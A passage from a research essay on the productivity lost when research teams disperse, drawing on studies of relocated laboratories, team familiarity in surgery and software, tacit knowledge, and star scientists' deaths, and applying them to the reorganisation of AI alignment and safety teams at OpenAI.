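Laboratories that had separated still grew less similar in the subjects they studied, while new neighbours became more similar in their topics and the papers they cited. New neighbours also took on more weak projects and more very good ones, while separated laboratories took on fewer of both. Catalini attributes this to proximity making joint work easier, which makes marginal ideas worth trying and helps collaborators put in the effort that an excellent project requires. The number of joint projects can therefore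 hold steady after a separation while the best ones become rarer.

The moves were short, so researchers could usually still meet on the same day, unlike the Soviet mathematicians whose partners emigrated. More importantly, each Jussieu laboratory moved as a group, and its students, technicians and senior scientists still worked side by side. The study therefore measures what happened to ties between teams and provides almost no evidence about the loss of ties within them.

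The results suggest that it matters where researchers go after their team disperses. Those who join a busy laboratory may soon find new collaborators there, while those who work alone from home may keep their old collaborators but will find it harder to meet new ones.

### Two research agencies in Kansas City

In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture moved most positions at two of its agencies from Washington to Kansas City. The Economic Research Service studies farming and food, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture awards research grants. Unlike the scientists at Jussieu, the staff had to move to another part of the country or lose their jobs.

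Most chose not to move. By the department's count in July 2019, 72 of the 171 people who had to decide at the Economic Research Service had agreed to go, as had 73 of the 224 at the grants agency. The share of working relationships that survived must have been smaller than the share of people who moved. If people had decided independently, both members would have moved in only about 18% of pairs in the first group and 11% in the second. Close colleagues may have decided jointly, which would have kept more of the important pairs together.

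In *Agency Relocations* (2022), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the loss of staff led to fewer reports from the Economic Research Service and slower processing of grants. Two years after the move, both agencies had largely recovered their size and productivity, but most of their employees were new and had less experience there than their predecessors.

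A hypothetical team of five illustrates the difference between the effect of people quitting and the effect of distance. Suppose each member would produce one paper a year alone, each of the ten pairs adds a tenth of a paper, and a pair working at a distance adds half as much.

| Situation | Individual output | Joint output | Total papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five together | 5 | 1 | 6 |
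| All five still working, in five different cities | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Three quit and two move together | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| The group then hires three equally able newcomers | 5 | 0.1 at first | 5.1 |

In this example, the team loses half a paper a year because of distance and almost four because of the resignations. Three of those four are papers that the people who quit would have written alone. The agency loses that work, but the field may not lose all of it, since an economist who leaves the government can take a post at a university and continue there.

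Hiring replacements restores most of the output before the new team develops any team-specific capital. An auditor might reasonably describe the group as largely recovered if it produces 5.1 papers instead of 6. The recovery in Kansas City therefore shows that the agencies could replace people within about two years, but not that they had rebuilt the old working relationships or that those relationships were worth little. Counts of reports and processing times also don't measure whether the work was as good as before.

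The move to Kansas City provides little evidence of how distance affected the people who stayed. Those who moved often ended up in the same city together, and within months the pandemic sent office workers across the country home. The audit links the drop in output to the loss of staff, and its findings do not suggest that distance did comparable damage.

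## Experiments and close observation of groups that work together

Studies of deaths, bankruptcies and job moves infer the value of working together from how output changes after people part. Experiments can test it more directly because the researchers decide who trains with whom and can watch the groups work. In one series of experiments, people who had trained together did better than equally trained strangers, but lost the advantage when the researchers mixed up the groups. Evidence from hospitals suggests that new partners can build much of this kind of advantage within about two years. Physicists who tried to copy each other's equipment needed a different kind of knowledge, which one skilled person could bring to a new laboratory.

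### Assembling a radio

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught students to assemble a radio, some in groups of three and others alone. A week later, everyone worked in same-sex groups of three. Students who had trained in a group kept the same partners, while those who had trained alone were put into new groups. Each group had to recall the assembly procedure and then build a radio.

The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. Liang and colleagues analysed videotapes of the groups and attributed this advantage mainly to transactive memory, a shared sense of who knows what. Argote and Ren (2012) list three signs that researchers look for: members remember different parts of the task, trust each other's knowledge, and work together smoothly. In a radio group, one student might remember where the parts go and another how to wire them, and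 neither would stop to check the other's work.

The videotapes are weaker evidence than the radios. A group that remembers the procedure well will probably look confident and well coordinated on tape, regardless of why it remembers. The students who trained in groups might also have learned how to work in groups generally, or come to like their partners.

In *Socially Shared Cognition at Work* (1996), Moreland, Argote and Krishnan trained some students in groups and then moved them into new groups. Other students trained alone and then did a team-building exercise with their future partners. Neither kind of group did better than groups whose members had only trained alone. The only groups that did better were those that had trained together and stayed together.

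The reshuffled students are the closest laboratory equivalent of a dispersed team. They kept everything they had learned individually, used the same equipment, and worked with people who had the same training. In the equation for two researchers, *a* and *b* stayed the same while the joint term fell to roughly zero.

*The Effects of Manipulating Salience of Expertise and Membership Change on Transactive Memory*, a psychology dissertation, describes several ways a reshuffle might do this damage. A member who was the expert on a subject in her old group may stop concentrating on it because she doesn't know whether she is still the expert. Members who don't know who the expert is may all memorise the same things, or fail to defer to the right person when the group needs an answer. In a new research group, two people might each spend a week reading the same papers because neither knows that the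 other has taken on the subject.

### When only some members change

In a laboratory study, *Group Cognition, Membership Change, and Performance* (2007), Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues found that groups that had lost some of their members tended to keep the division of expertise that the remaining members had developed in the original group. That division no longer suited the people in the group, and their performance suffered.

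Suppose Ana looked after the wiring in a group of three, Ben the parts and Carl the order of the steps. Dora, who is excellent at wiring, replaces Carl. Ana and Ben may expect her to take over the order of the steps because that was Carl's job, which wastes her skill and leaves the wiring to someone less able. A completely new group would not have this habit. In a supplementary study, researchers could avoid the problem by telling the remaining members, before they started the task, to think about what the group collectively knew. This is easy to do, but it depends on someone noticing that the group needs it.

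Joint moves could cause the same problem. Two researchers who move together keep their working relationship, but may also continue to divide the work as they did in the old team, even when a new colleague could do part of it better. The harm is probably small or temporary in most cases, since the star analysts who changed banks with colleagues showed no significant fall in performance.

Less is known about groups that shrink. Most research on changing teams has concentrated on newcomers, as Bedwell (2019) points out in *Adaptive Team Performance*, although teams often lose members without replacing them when an organisation cuts staff. If a research team lost a member this way after a funding cut, the remaining members would have no newcomer to train, but nobody would be responsible for the knowledge the departed member had kept for the group.

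### From radios to research

The students in these experiments had little at stake and had known each other for little more than a training session. Their task had a correct procedure that the experimenters already knew. A research group can look up a forgotten step in its files, so losing a shared memory may hurt it less than it hurt the radio groups. But much of a research group's work has no procedure to look up, and the loss could be greater in that work.

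The experiments were also short, which limits what they can show about recovery. The reshuffled groups were at a disadvantage partly because they had no time to practise together. If three students can develop a useful transactive memory in one training session, a reshuffled group could presumably do so just as fast. Knowledge that takes years to build could not have formed in any of these groups, so the experiments don't show how long it takes to replace.

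In *Transactive Memory Systems, Learning, and Learning Transfer*, Lewis and colleagues (2005) tested whether groups could learn general principles from particular tasks. Groups that already had a transactive memory and had done two tasks of the same kind were more likely to develop an abstract understanding of the principles behind them. Since much of research involves working out general principles from separate cases, this supports the idea that a dispersed team loses future discoveries as well as stored facts.

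Later studies have also linked transactive memory to group performance outside the laboratory. Lewis and Herndon report a consistently positive relationship in both laboratory and field research, and Argote and Ren mention consulting, product assembly and software development as settings. The field studies are less convincing evidence that transactive memory improves performance, because a group that does well is likely to stay together, which gives its members more time to learn who knows what.

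### Doctors who have treated patients together

Hospitals provide a better test of experienced people doing difficult work. Chen (2021), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, studied older American patients who had blocked heart arteries either widened with a balloon and a stent or bypassed by a surgeon. Other doctors look after the patient before and after the procedure, about three on average for a stent and six for a bypass. Chen measured a team's shared experience by counting the hospital visits these doctors had made in the previous two years to patients of the doctor who performed the procedure.

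Good doctors might prefer to work with each other, which would make shared experience look more valuable than it is. Chen therefore focused on patients who arrived through the emergency department. Doctors' schedules are usually fixed weeks ahead, and a patient with a heart attack cannot wait for a particular doctor, so chance largely determines whether the proceduralist knows the colleagues on duty. Chen found that, among patients of the same proceduralist, those treated by familiar and unfamiliar teams had almost identical predicted risks of death.

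| Emergency patients | Stent | Bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | About 76,000 | About 14,000 |
| Deaths within 30 days of discharge, least experienced teams | 6.2% | 9.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days of discharge, most experienced teams | 3.9% | 7.1% |
| Estimated change in deaths per standard deviation of shared experience | −10% | −14% |

In the table, "experienced" refers to experience working together. The death rates are simple averages, while the last row adjusts for differences between patients, doctors and hospitals, including how many procedures each doctor had done. The estimate for bypass patients is imprecise, compatible with anything from about a 1% to a 27% reduction in deaths. A second analysis, which added patients who had not come through the emergency department, found similar reductions of 10% and 13%, and its estimate for bypasses was more precise.

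Chen also interviewed nine doctors about what they learn from working together. Those who look after patients said they learn which drugs and stents a proceduralist prefers, and when he or she likes patients to get out of bed. Proceduralists said familiar colleagues tell them about complications sooner. Because this knowledge is about particular people, much of it would be useless to a doctor who moved to another hospital.

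For each standard deviation increase in shared experience, patients' hospital stays were about 5% to 6% shorter and they had 4% to 5% fewer tests, so the benefit did not come from familiar teams doing more for their patients. A doctor's own experience could not easily replace experience with colleagues. For stents, the doctor performing the procedure would need experience about four standard deviations above average before familiarity with the rest of the team stopped mattering.

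### Whether the doctors suited each other or learned

Chen studied pairs of doctors, each made up of a proceduralist and the doctor who provided most of the patient's other care. Some pairs may work well together from the start, so Chen followed the same pairs over time to separate this from learning. Patients did better as a pair gained experience, and the estimated benefit was at least as large as in comparisons between pairs. Allowing each pair to have its own fixed quality hardly improved the model's predictions of who would die.

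In the equation for two researchers, this means that *g*, the gain from time together, matters more than *m*, how well the partners suit each other. Jaravel and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about inventors, but Chen's evidence for learning is stronger because her count of recent shared patients measures experience more directly than their method did.

Familiarity mattered more in complicated cases. Deaths fell by more than twice as many percentage points among the quarter of stent patients with the highest predicted risk of death as among the others. Chen suggests that colleagues need to understand each other better when they have fewer set rules to follow. Research has few set rules, so this result gives some reason to expect shared experience to matter there too.

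Among stent patients, however, shared experience had no measurable benefit when the doctors belonged to the same medical practice. The whole effect came from doctors in different practices, who treated most of the patients. Chen attributes this to the common rules a practice gives its members and their chances to get to know each other outside their joint cases. If so, researchers who already share methods, code and conventions should need less time to get used to a new partner. But doctors in the same practice may also have already acquired plenty of team-specific capital in ways that Chen's count did not capture.

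A realistic change in team stability would have a modest effect. Chen calculated that if hospitals halved the number of colleagues each proceduralist worked with over two years, from about 150 to 75, deaths would fall by about 4%. But even 75 is many more partners than most researchers have, and few of the teams in the data had worked together often.

### Software teams and referring doctors

Software development is closer to the daily work of many AI researchers. Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009) studied an Indian software company whose teams changed from one project to the next. They measured a team's familiarity by how many times, on average, its members had worked with one another. *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact*, an article for managers, describes the data as 1,004 projects with 11,376 employees. It reports that more familiar teams generally performed better, on measures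 that included the number of defects in their software. Teams whose members had more varied experience tended to do worse, but highly familiar teams could avoid this.

Managers may keep successful teams together or give them the easier projects, so the relationship could arise partly because good performance leads to familiarity. Chen criticizes earlier management studies of past collaborators on similar grounds, and largely avoids the problem by studying emergency patients. The software results are therefore useful mainly as a sign that the pattern also occurs outside hospitals.

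In *Unpacking Team Familiarity*, Staats studied three years of projects at a large Indian software company and found that experience working together in the same location improved performance significantly more than experience working together from different places. A dispersed researcher who builds a new partnership by video call may therefore need longer to work as well with the new partner as with an old one from a shared office.

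Collaborators can still benefit from knowing each other when they work in different places. *Team Formation and Performance* examined how American family doctors refer patients to specialists, who often work elsewhere. Patients had lower healthcare costs if their doctor sent most referrals to a small set of specialists, and the quality of care was not discernibly lower. These doctors seem to have gained from dealing repeatedly with the same people.

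### How long a new team needs

Chen counted only the previous two years of shared work, because earlier research had found that the value of experience fades. Two doctors who had never met could therefore reach the highest level of experience in her data within two years if they shared enough patients. The results were similar when she counted one year or three. This suggests that new partners can catch up fairly quickly. However, doctors who had often worked together recently had probably also done so earlier, and that older experience may still have helped.

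The amount of contact was modest. Teams in the top group had at least 25 recorded visits per doctor, but Chen had records for only a fifth of patients. Judging by her simulations, the true number was perhaps five to nine times higher, or one or two visits a week. Two researchers who talk several times a day would have that many exchanges within about three months.

Researchers would not necessarily learn as much about their colleagues from working together as doctors would, because research gives slower feedback. A doctor finds out within days whether a colleague was right about a patient. A researcher may have to see several projects through to learn how far to trust a colleague's judgment about which ones are promising. If each takes six months, four projects take two years.

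Together with the earlier evidence, this suggests that a new research team probably needs a few weeks to learn who knows what and two to five years to match an established team. Two years fits the doctors and the analysts who moved between equally good banks. Five years comes from the inventors and German scientists whose output largely recovered within about that time after they lost their colleagues. Five years could be too short to match a very old partnership, since Jaravel and colleagues found no sign that the gains from time together level off.

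The difference between two years and five greatly affects the total loss. The two researchers together produced eight papers a year, two of which depended on their partnership. Suppose both find new partners at once, the two missing papers a year come back at a steady rate, and the old partnership would not have improved further. Had they stayed together, they would have produced 40 papers in five years.

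| Time for new partnerships to catch up | Papers lost in five years | Share of expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.5 | 1% |
| Two years | 2 | 5% |
| Five years | 5 | 12.5% |
| Never | 10 | 25% |

Researchers also lose two papers for each year they spend looking for partners. A researcher who spends a year without a suitable colleague could easily lose as many papers as she would during the slow start of her next partnership.

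### Copying a laser

A new team may also need knowledge that other groups have but have not written down. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces the spread of a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built one could make the simpler version in a few days. Yet nobody he interviewed had built one using only written sources, though several had tried.

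Some of the omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article should prove that you have done something without enabling anyone else to do it. Others arose because even an accurate drawing can leave out what matters. Physics Today's *Q&A* with Collins describes a circuit diagram that showed a wire from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode, but not how long the wire should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the long wire this required would stop the laser from working. A visitor to a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

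Written information could also make the job look harder than it was. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A second laboratory found that precision impossible to achieve. But a British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

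Contact with a working group was necessary but often not enough. Many laboratories failed after a first visit and had to make further visits and telephone calls, partly because the successful builders did not fully understand their own lasers. One builder had four contradictory theories of how the laser worked. Another group's success depended on a property of its transformer that everyone had thought unimportant, and only an experienced visitor noticed this.

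### Learning to measure sapphire

The Glasgow physicists who tried to repeat the Russian measurements of sapphire faced similar gaps. A book by the Moscow group mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but no one had a way to describe the right amount. The book also had a drawing of a crystal hanging from a very short thread, which, according to Collins, readers could easily have taken for a simplified sketch. The Glasgow group had been using longer threads, which are more likely to vibrate at the crystal's own frequency and drain its energy.

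The visitor from Moscow also worked faster. The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the apparatus for about two and a half hours before each measurement. He halved that time by accepting a poorer vacuum for trial runs and saving the best vacuum for the final run. This shortcut would probably never have appeared in a paper, because it did not affect the final result, but it let the group try many more arrangements.

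Watching him also taught the Glasgow physicists how long to persist. After his first visit, they spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging a crystal he had left with them, and never measured a Q above about 20 million. He then checked his notebooks and told them that the crystal was not as good as he had said. In other circumstances they might have concluded that the Russian results were wrong. They kept going because they trusted him and had seen how carefully he worked, although they had not yet seen him obtain a high Q.

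### What one person can carry

One person could carry most of this knowledge to another laboratory, as a Glasgow physicist did in taking the sapphire technique to Stanford. Four of the twelve transfers of the laser that Collins traced involved someone working for a long period in another laboratory. But the person needed practical experience. Two groups tried to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed.

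The radio groups' advantage could not be transferred in this way. The students took everything they had learned into their new groups, but the advantage lay in how three people's knowledge fitted together. The doctors' knowledge is partly transferable. A doctor who knows a surgeon's habits could explain some of them to a replacement, but would have no use for that knowledge at a hospital where the surgeon does not work.

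Taber (2013) explains in a review that Collins later came to regard the craft knowledge that laboratories pass on by exchanging staff as "collective" tacit knowledge, located in society and not just in individual brains. This does not make it team-specific capital, although the term "collective" can confuse the two. A whole community of physicists can share a craft, and one trained member can bring it to a laboratory full of strangers.

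When a team disperses, the people who have mastered a craft of this kind can spread it only if their new employers have a use for it and they are willing to teach it. Competition can make them unwilling. Most of the British laboratories building the laser gave each other little help, even after Collins had told them who else was working on it. One physicist said he always told visitors the truth, "but not the whole truth".

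## When new teams do better than old ones

Nearly all the evidence so far has been about survivors, the people who lost a collaborator and carried on. The field's total output on a question, which includes everyone else's work, can fall much less than the survivors' own output. It could even rise while every member of the old team does worse, if the break-up makes room for better researchers or frees people from an outdated method.

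Something like this happens in biomedical research after a star scientist dies. The evidence that new teams do better than old ones is weaker, and most of it supports adding newcomers to a team rather than breaking it up.

### Outsiders who enter after a star's death

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It also covered people who worked on the same problems but had never published with the star, whereas *Superstar Extinction* had followed only the stars' coauthors.

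To do this, the researchers needed to define areas of research without relying on who knew whom. For each paper on which the star was last author in the five years before the death, they defined a subfield as all the papers that PubMed, an index of biomedical research, lists as related to it. PubMed's algorithm compares subject keywords and the words in titles and abstracts, and ignores citations and coauthorship. For example, a 1998 paper on yeast from Ira Herskowitz's laboratory had 72 related articles. Herskowitz was last author of twelve papers in his final five years, so he accounts for twelve subfields.

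The researchers compared the 3,076 subfields of the 452 stars who died with 31,142 similar subfields of stars who had lived, leaving out the stars' own papers. After a star's death, papers by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7% and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Both changes grew over time and showed no sign of fading within ten years.

Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers in these subfields. In a subfield that would otherwise have produced 100 papers, their output would fall from 11 to about 9, while other people's would rise from 89 to about 97. The total would rise by about 5%, which is also what Azoulay and colleagues estimate directly. Their estimate is compatible with anything from no change to a gain of about 11%, and it leaves out the papers the star would have written.

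The extra papers were unusually good, judging by citations. The table shows the change in papers by people who had never published with the star, grouped by each paper's rank among all those published in the same year.

| Citation rank | Change in papers | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% | None |
| Second quarter | +1% | None |
| Third quarter | +3% | None |
| Top 25% to top 5% | +13% | 1% level |
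| Top 5% to top 1% | +26% | 1% level |
| Top 1% | +38% | 1% level |

These papers came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, though few were beginners. The star's existing rivals did not drive the growth. The outsiders worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere. The growth came entirely from papers that cited nothing else in the subfield.

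This is good evidence that new people can improve a subfield, but it is of little help in judging new teams, because a laboratory that moves into a subfield may have worked together for fifteen years. The researchers could also identify only those collaborators who held posts at American medical schools or had NIH grants, so the 8.6% includes some papers by the star's former students and technicians.

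### What had kept the outsiders away

Very few of the stars could have kept outsiders away by denying them grants or rejecting their papers. Only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH review panel in the five years before they died, and another three had edited a journal.

Azoulay and colleagues suggest instead that outsiders did not want to compete with such a prominent figure. When a star in the more highly cited half died, people who had never worked with that star published about 13% more papers. The increase was a statistically insignificant 4% for stars in the other half.

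The star's collaborators may also have kept outsiders out of the subfield. In the subfields of the more eminent stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 22% where research covered a wide range of topics and by 7% where it was narrower. They rose by about 14% where few of the star's collaborators sat on NIH panels, and did not rise where many did. Subfields whose members mostly published with one another also grew less. Azoulay and colleagues treat these comparisons as suggestive, because most of the differences are not statistically significant and the subfields may have differed in other ways.

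If they are right, the habits and trust that make a tightly knit team productive may also make its subfield harder for others to enter. Studies of the team's members would not detect this effect.

### Why a subfield's gain may not be a gain for science

After the star's death, the outsiders wrote more in the star's subfield and less elsewhere, without publishing more in total. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the outsiders took the subfield in productive directions but did not increase the total output of science. They decline to say whether society benefited, because that depends on what the outsiders would otherwise have discovered.

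In the working-paper version, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) write that stars are unlikely to be a net loss to science, but tend to keep their dominant position "a bit too long". Most of the growth followed the deaths of younger stars, and the effect was small when the star died at an advanced age, so the results do not simply show old scientists holding back young ones.

A shift of effort into one field can be valuable to someone who cares about that field in particular, even if total output stays the same. If a machine-learning researcher leaves video compression to study whether models deceive their users, alignment gains a researcher without any increase in machine-learning research overall. Dispersal can have the opposite effect, because a former alignment researcher who moves to video compression may be just as productive there but no longer contributes to alignment.

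### Machine-learning researchers and deep learning

An established team may also fall behind when the methods in its field change. In December 2012, a neural network called AlexNet achieved a breakthrough in image recognition, and within a few years deep learning had displaced much of the statistical work that had dominated machine learning. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) examined how researchers coped. It tracked 5,359 people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012, and followed their papers there until 2022.

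They measured the age of a researcher's team as the average number of earlier papers the researcher had written with each of that year's coauthors. A researcher who had previously written zero, one and five papers with her three coauthors would have a team age of two. Only papers at these two conferences count, so coauthors who had always published elsewhere would appear new to each other.

Researchers' papers had less impact in years when their teams were older. For each additional earlier paper, their work ranked about 3.5 percentile points lower in citations among papers from the same conference and year. Bao and colleagues also report that older teams produced fewer papers, but this result is much less secure. When they controlled only for the number and status of coauthors, researchers with older teams published slightly more. The link disappeared when they also controlled for each researcher's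 previous output and choice of topics. It became negative only when they also let the effects of coauthors' familiarity, number and status depend on one another. In the simpler of two versions of that model, the estimate seems to be negative only for researchers with fewer than about three coauthors.

Bao and colleagues measured persistence separately, scoring from 0 to 100 how closely the text of each researcher's new papers matched that of their earlier ones. After 2012, researchers who scored ten points higher published about 0.28 more papers a year, but their papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations. Before deep learning, persistence had no clear link with impact. The difference in citation ranking was close to zero until 2015 and then grew.

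Older teams had less impact and changed topics less. But the 3.5-point estimate of the difference in impact already accounts for topic persistence, so something else must explain most of it. The estimate is also an average over all twenty years, so it doesn't show that older teams did any worse after deep learning arrived than before.

None of these links shows cause and effect. The main estimates compare researchers with their own records in other years, which removes fixed differences in ability, but researchers choose their topics and coauthors. They may recruit new people when they have an exciting idea, or fall back on old friends when a project is going badly. Bao and colleagues found that changes in the popularity of topics explained about a fifth of the penalty for persistence. They also matched 926 pairs of researchers who had similar records before 2013 but differed in persistence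 afterwards. The persistent ones published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their impact was about one percentile point lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bao and colleagues say this comparison does not establish cause and effect either.

Persistence may still have been a reasonable choice during this upheaval. When Bao and colleagues multiplied each researcher's number of papers by the papers' average citation rank, the result rose with persistence. But researchers who changed direction were more likely to write papers in the top 5% or 10%, so the better strategy depends on whether a field needs a steady supply of sound papers or a few outstanding ones.

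### New members and original work

Zeng and colleagues (2021) looked for a link between new teams and originality in 482,566 physics papers published between 1893 and 2010. They defined a team's freshness as the share of its members who had never published with any of the others. About 54% of two-person teams were completely fresh, compared with under 5% of eight-person teams.

The study measured originality with the disruption index, which is based on whether later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. Suppose three later papers cite only the paper itself, one cites both the paper and something in its reference list, and one cites only something in the list. The index is (3 − 1) / (3 + 1 + 1), or 0.4. It ranges from 1, when the paper completely replaces its predecessors in later citations, to −1, when every later paper cites it alongside them.

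Fresher teams had higher scores, particularly when the teams were large. The differences were consistent but small, and average scores were typically within a few hundredths of zero. Fresh teams' papers received fewer citations over ten years, but this difference disappeared when Zeng and colleagues compared teams whose members had been similarly productive. They warn that it is unclear which causes which, since a physicist with an original idea may put together a new team to pursue it.

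The study found that new members mattered more to originality than new relationships did, which is its most useful result for judging dispersal. Among teams with the same share of newcomers, those whose other members had rarely worked together scored no higher on originality than those whose other members knew each other well. A team of eight could therefore recruit two newcomers and keep its existing partnerships with no apparent loss of originality.

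Later studies have found similar patterns. Kamal and Baten (2025), in *Beginner's Charm*, analysed more than 28 million articles and found that teams with a larger share of first-time authors scored higher for disruption. But this result relies on the same index, which has serious problems. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) shows that scores fall automatically as reference lists grow longer. An established team is also likely to cite its own earlier papers, and later papers in the area will probably cite both those and the new one, which lowers the new paper's score however good it is. A high score also does not make a paper important. Deng, Gu and colleagues, in *The critical role of persistent disruption in advancing science*, point out that highly disruptive papers may receive very few citations.

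Results are more mixed in studies that use citations instead. Boekhout, Heemskerk and colleagues (2025), in *Freshness, Persistence and Success of Scientific Teams*, identified about 10 million groups of researchers who had published together repeatedly. A group's chance of writing a paper in the most-cited 1% declined after its second year but was still above the average for all papers in its last year.

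Boekhout and colleagues argue that freshness makes groups more successful and that successful groups then stay together in the hope of repeating their success. The second claim weakens the first, because if groups stay together after an early success, the early papers of lasting groups will look better than their later ones even if time together makes no difference. The study also found that new groups succeeded sooner when some members had already worked together. Boekhout and colleagues recommend that researchers whose collaborations are not succeeding find new partners while keeping some of the old ones.

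Liu, Jaiswal and colleagues found in *Team formation and team impact* (2022) that new members helped medium-sized and large teams up to a point, but lowered the impact of small ones. In an earlier version, *Team formation and team performance* (2022), the best share of newcomers was about 30%, or one or two people in a team of five. A researcher who joins four strangers after a dispersal may be in a team where everyone is new to everyone else, which is far above that share.

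### How the losses and gains fit together

The gains to subfields and the losses among survivors occur in the same data, since collaborators published a fifth less in the subfields where outsiders published more. Measuring only the collaborators' decline would exaggerate the damage to the subfield, but that decline would be hidden in figures for the subfield as a whole.

The findings on changing methods are also compatible with the idea that experience together is valuable. Partners' knowledge of each other should remain useful when methods change, but their skill with a shared method may become worthless. A team can therefore be very good at a method and also slow to give it up.

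The two researchers from the earlier examples would produce 40 papers in five years together, or 35 if they parted and their new partnerships took five years to catch up. If their method became outdated, so that each paper using it was worth half as much, they would lose the equivalent of four papers for every year they delayed changing it. Parting would be better only if staying together would delay the change by more than 15 months, or by more than six months if new partnerships took two years to catch up.

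This comparison overstates the case for separating. It assumes that both researchers would adopt the new method as soon as they separated, but Bao and colleagues measured persistence in individuals, who can take an old method to a new team. It also assumes a penalty of half a paper's value, which is much larger than the few percentile points they found in machine learning.

### Which conditions fit alignment research

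Methods in alignment change quickly because a technique that works on one generation of models may not work on the next. This is the best reason to think the field might benefit from some turnover. An established team could spend years refining a technique that no longer matters, and newcomers from other parts of machine learning might notice sooner.

The other conditions fit alignment research less well. The life sciences had many potential entrants, with more than 200,000 faculty members at American medical schools alone, and many already had laboratories and related skills. Machine learning also has many capable researchers, but few are likely to be ready to take over an alignment project at short notice. The stars' deaths also left research funding in place, and the number of NIH grants linked to papers by people outside the star's circle rose by about 12%. If an alignment team breaks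 up because its funding has ended, outsiders will face the same shortage.

Access to equipment could be another obstacle. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over more often in fields that depend on expensive, specialised equipment, though they found similar results in subfields with many large clinical trials. They leave open whether their findings apply to industrial research. Someone who wants to replace a team that studied a company's unreleased models needs the company's permission, however good her ideas are.

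Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that control by a few leading figures might help a young field by letting researchers build on shared assumptions and methods. Alignment is young enough for this to apply, though a small group with the wrong assumptions could do lasting harm. Many alignment teams are also small. Liu and colleagues found that new members lowered the impact of small teams, and Zeng and colleagues found that small teams benefited least from freshness.

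A pause could change these conditions by freeing researchers who had been building more capable models, some of whom could move into alignment if someone paid them to. Methods would probably also change more slowly, since fewer new kinds of model would appear. Established teams' expertise would then be less likely to go out of date, so there would be less reason to break them up than there is now.

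## Alignment teams that have already been broken up

AI companies have dissolved or reorganised several alignment and safety teams while development went on as usual. OpenAI's reorganisations are the best documented. About half of its long-term safety staff left within months of the first reorganisation, but in later ones most team members seem to have moved to other jobs inside the company. Public records show fairly well where people went and which published ideas survived, but provide much less evidence of how much research the companies lost.

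### Reorganisations at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team. Both resigned on 14 May 2024. Within days, Quartz reported, OpenAI confirmed it had disbanded the team and said its other research groups would absorb the work.

More people left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, estimated that about 30 people there had worked on the long-term safety of highly capable AI and that about 16 remained in August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). His estimate includes people outside the Superalignment team. He added that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

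In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, announced that he was leaving. The team had advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for much more capable AI. Brundage wrote that its economists would join OpenAI's chief economist, the other members would move to various teams, and some projects would pass to a new team called Mission Alignment.

OpenAI announced Mission Alignment on 25 September 2024, with Joshua Achiam as its leader. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team was meant to promote the company's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity, so research was probably only part of its work. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, gave Achiam the title of chief futurist and moved the other six or seven members to other teams. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reported that a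 spokesperson called this a routine reorganisation and said those members were doing similar work in their new roles, but could not say exactly where they had gone. Çıtak (2026) describes the change as part of a wider shift towards spreading safety work across research and product departments. Any project that had come from AGI Readiness had by then changed hands twice in about sixteen months.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese. Citing Wired, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving and that Saachi Jain would take over temporarily. Stan also noted that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader once before in the previous two years.

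Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. According to a summary of that report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and nobody seemed to have lost a job. On 18 August an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin's publication, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

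According to both accounts, several specialists now share the work, but the accounts differ on whether those specialists still form a team. Team-specific capital depends on whether they still work with one another, which neither account establishes.

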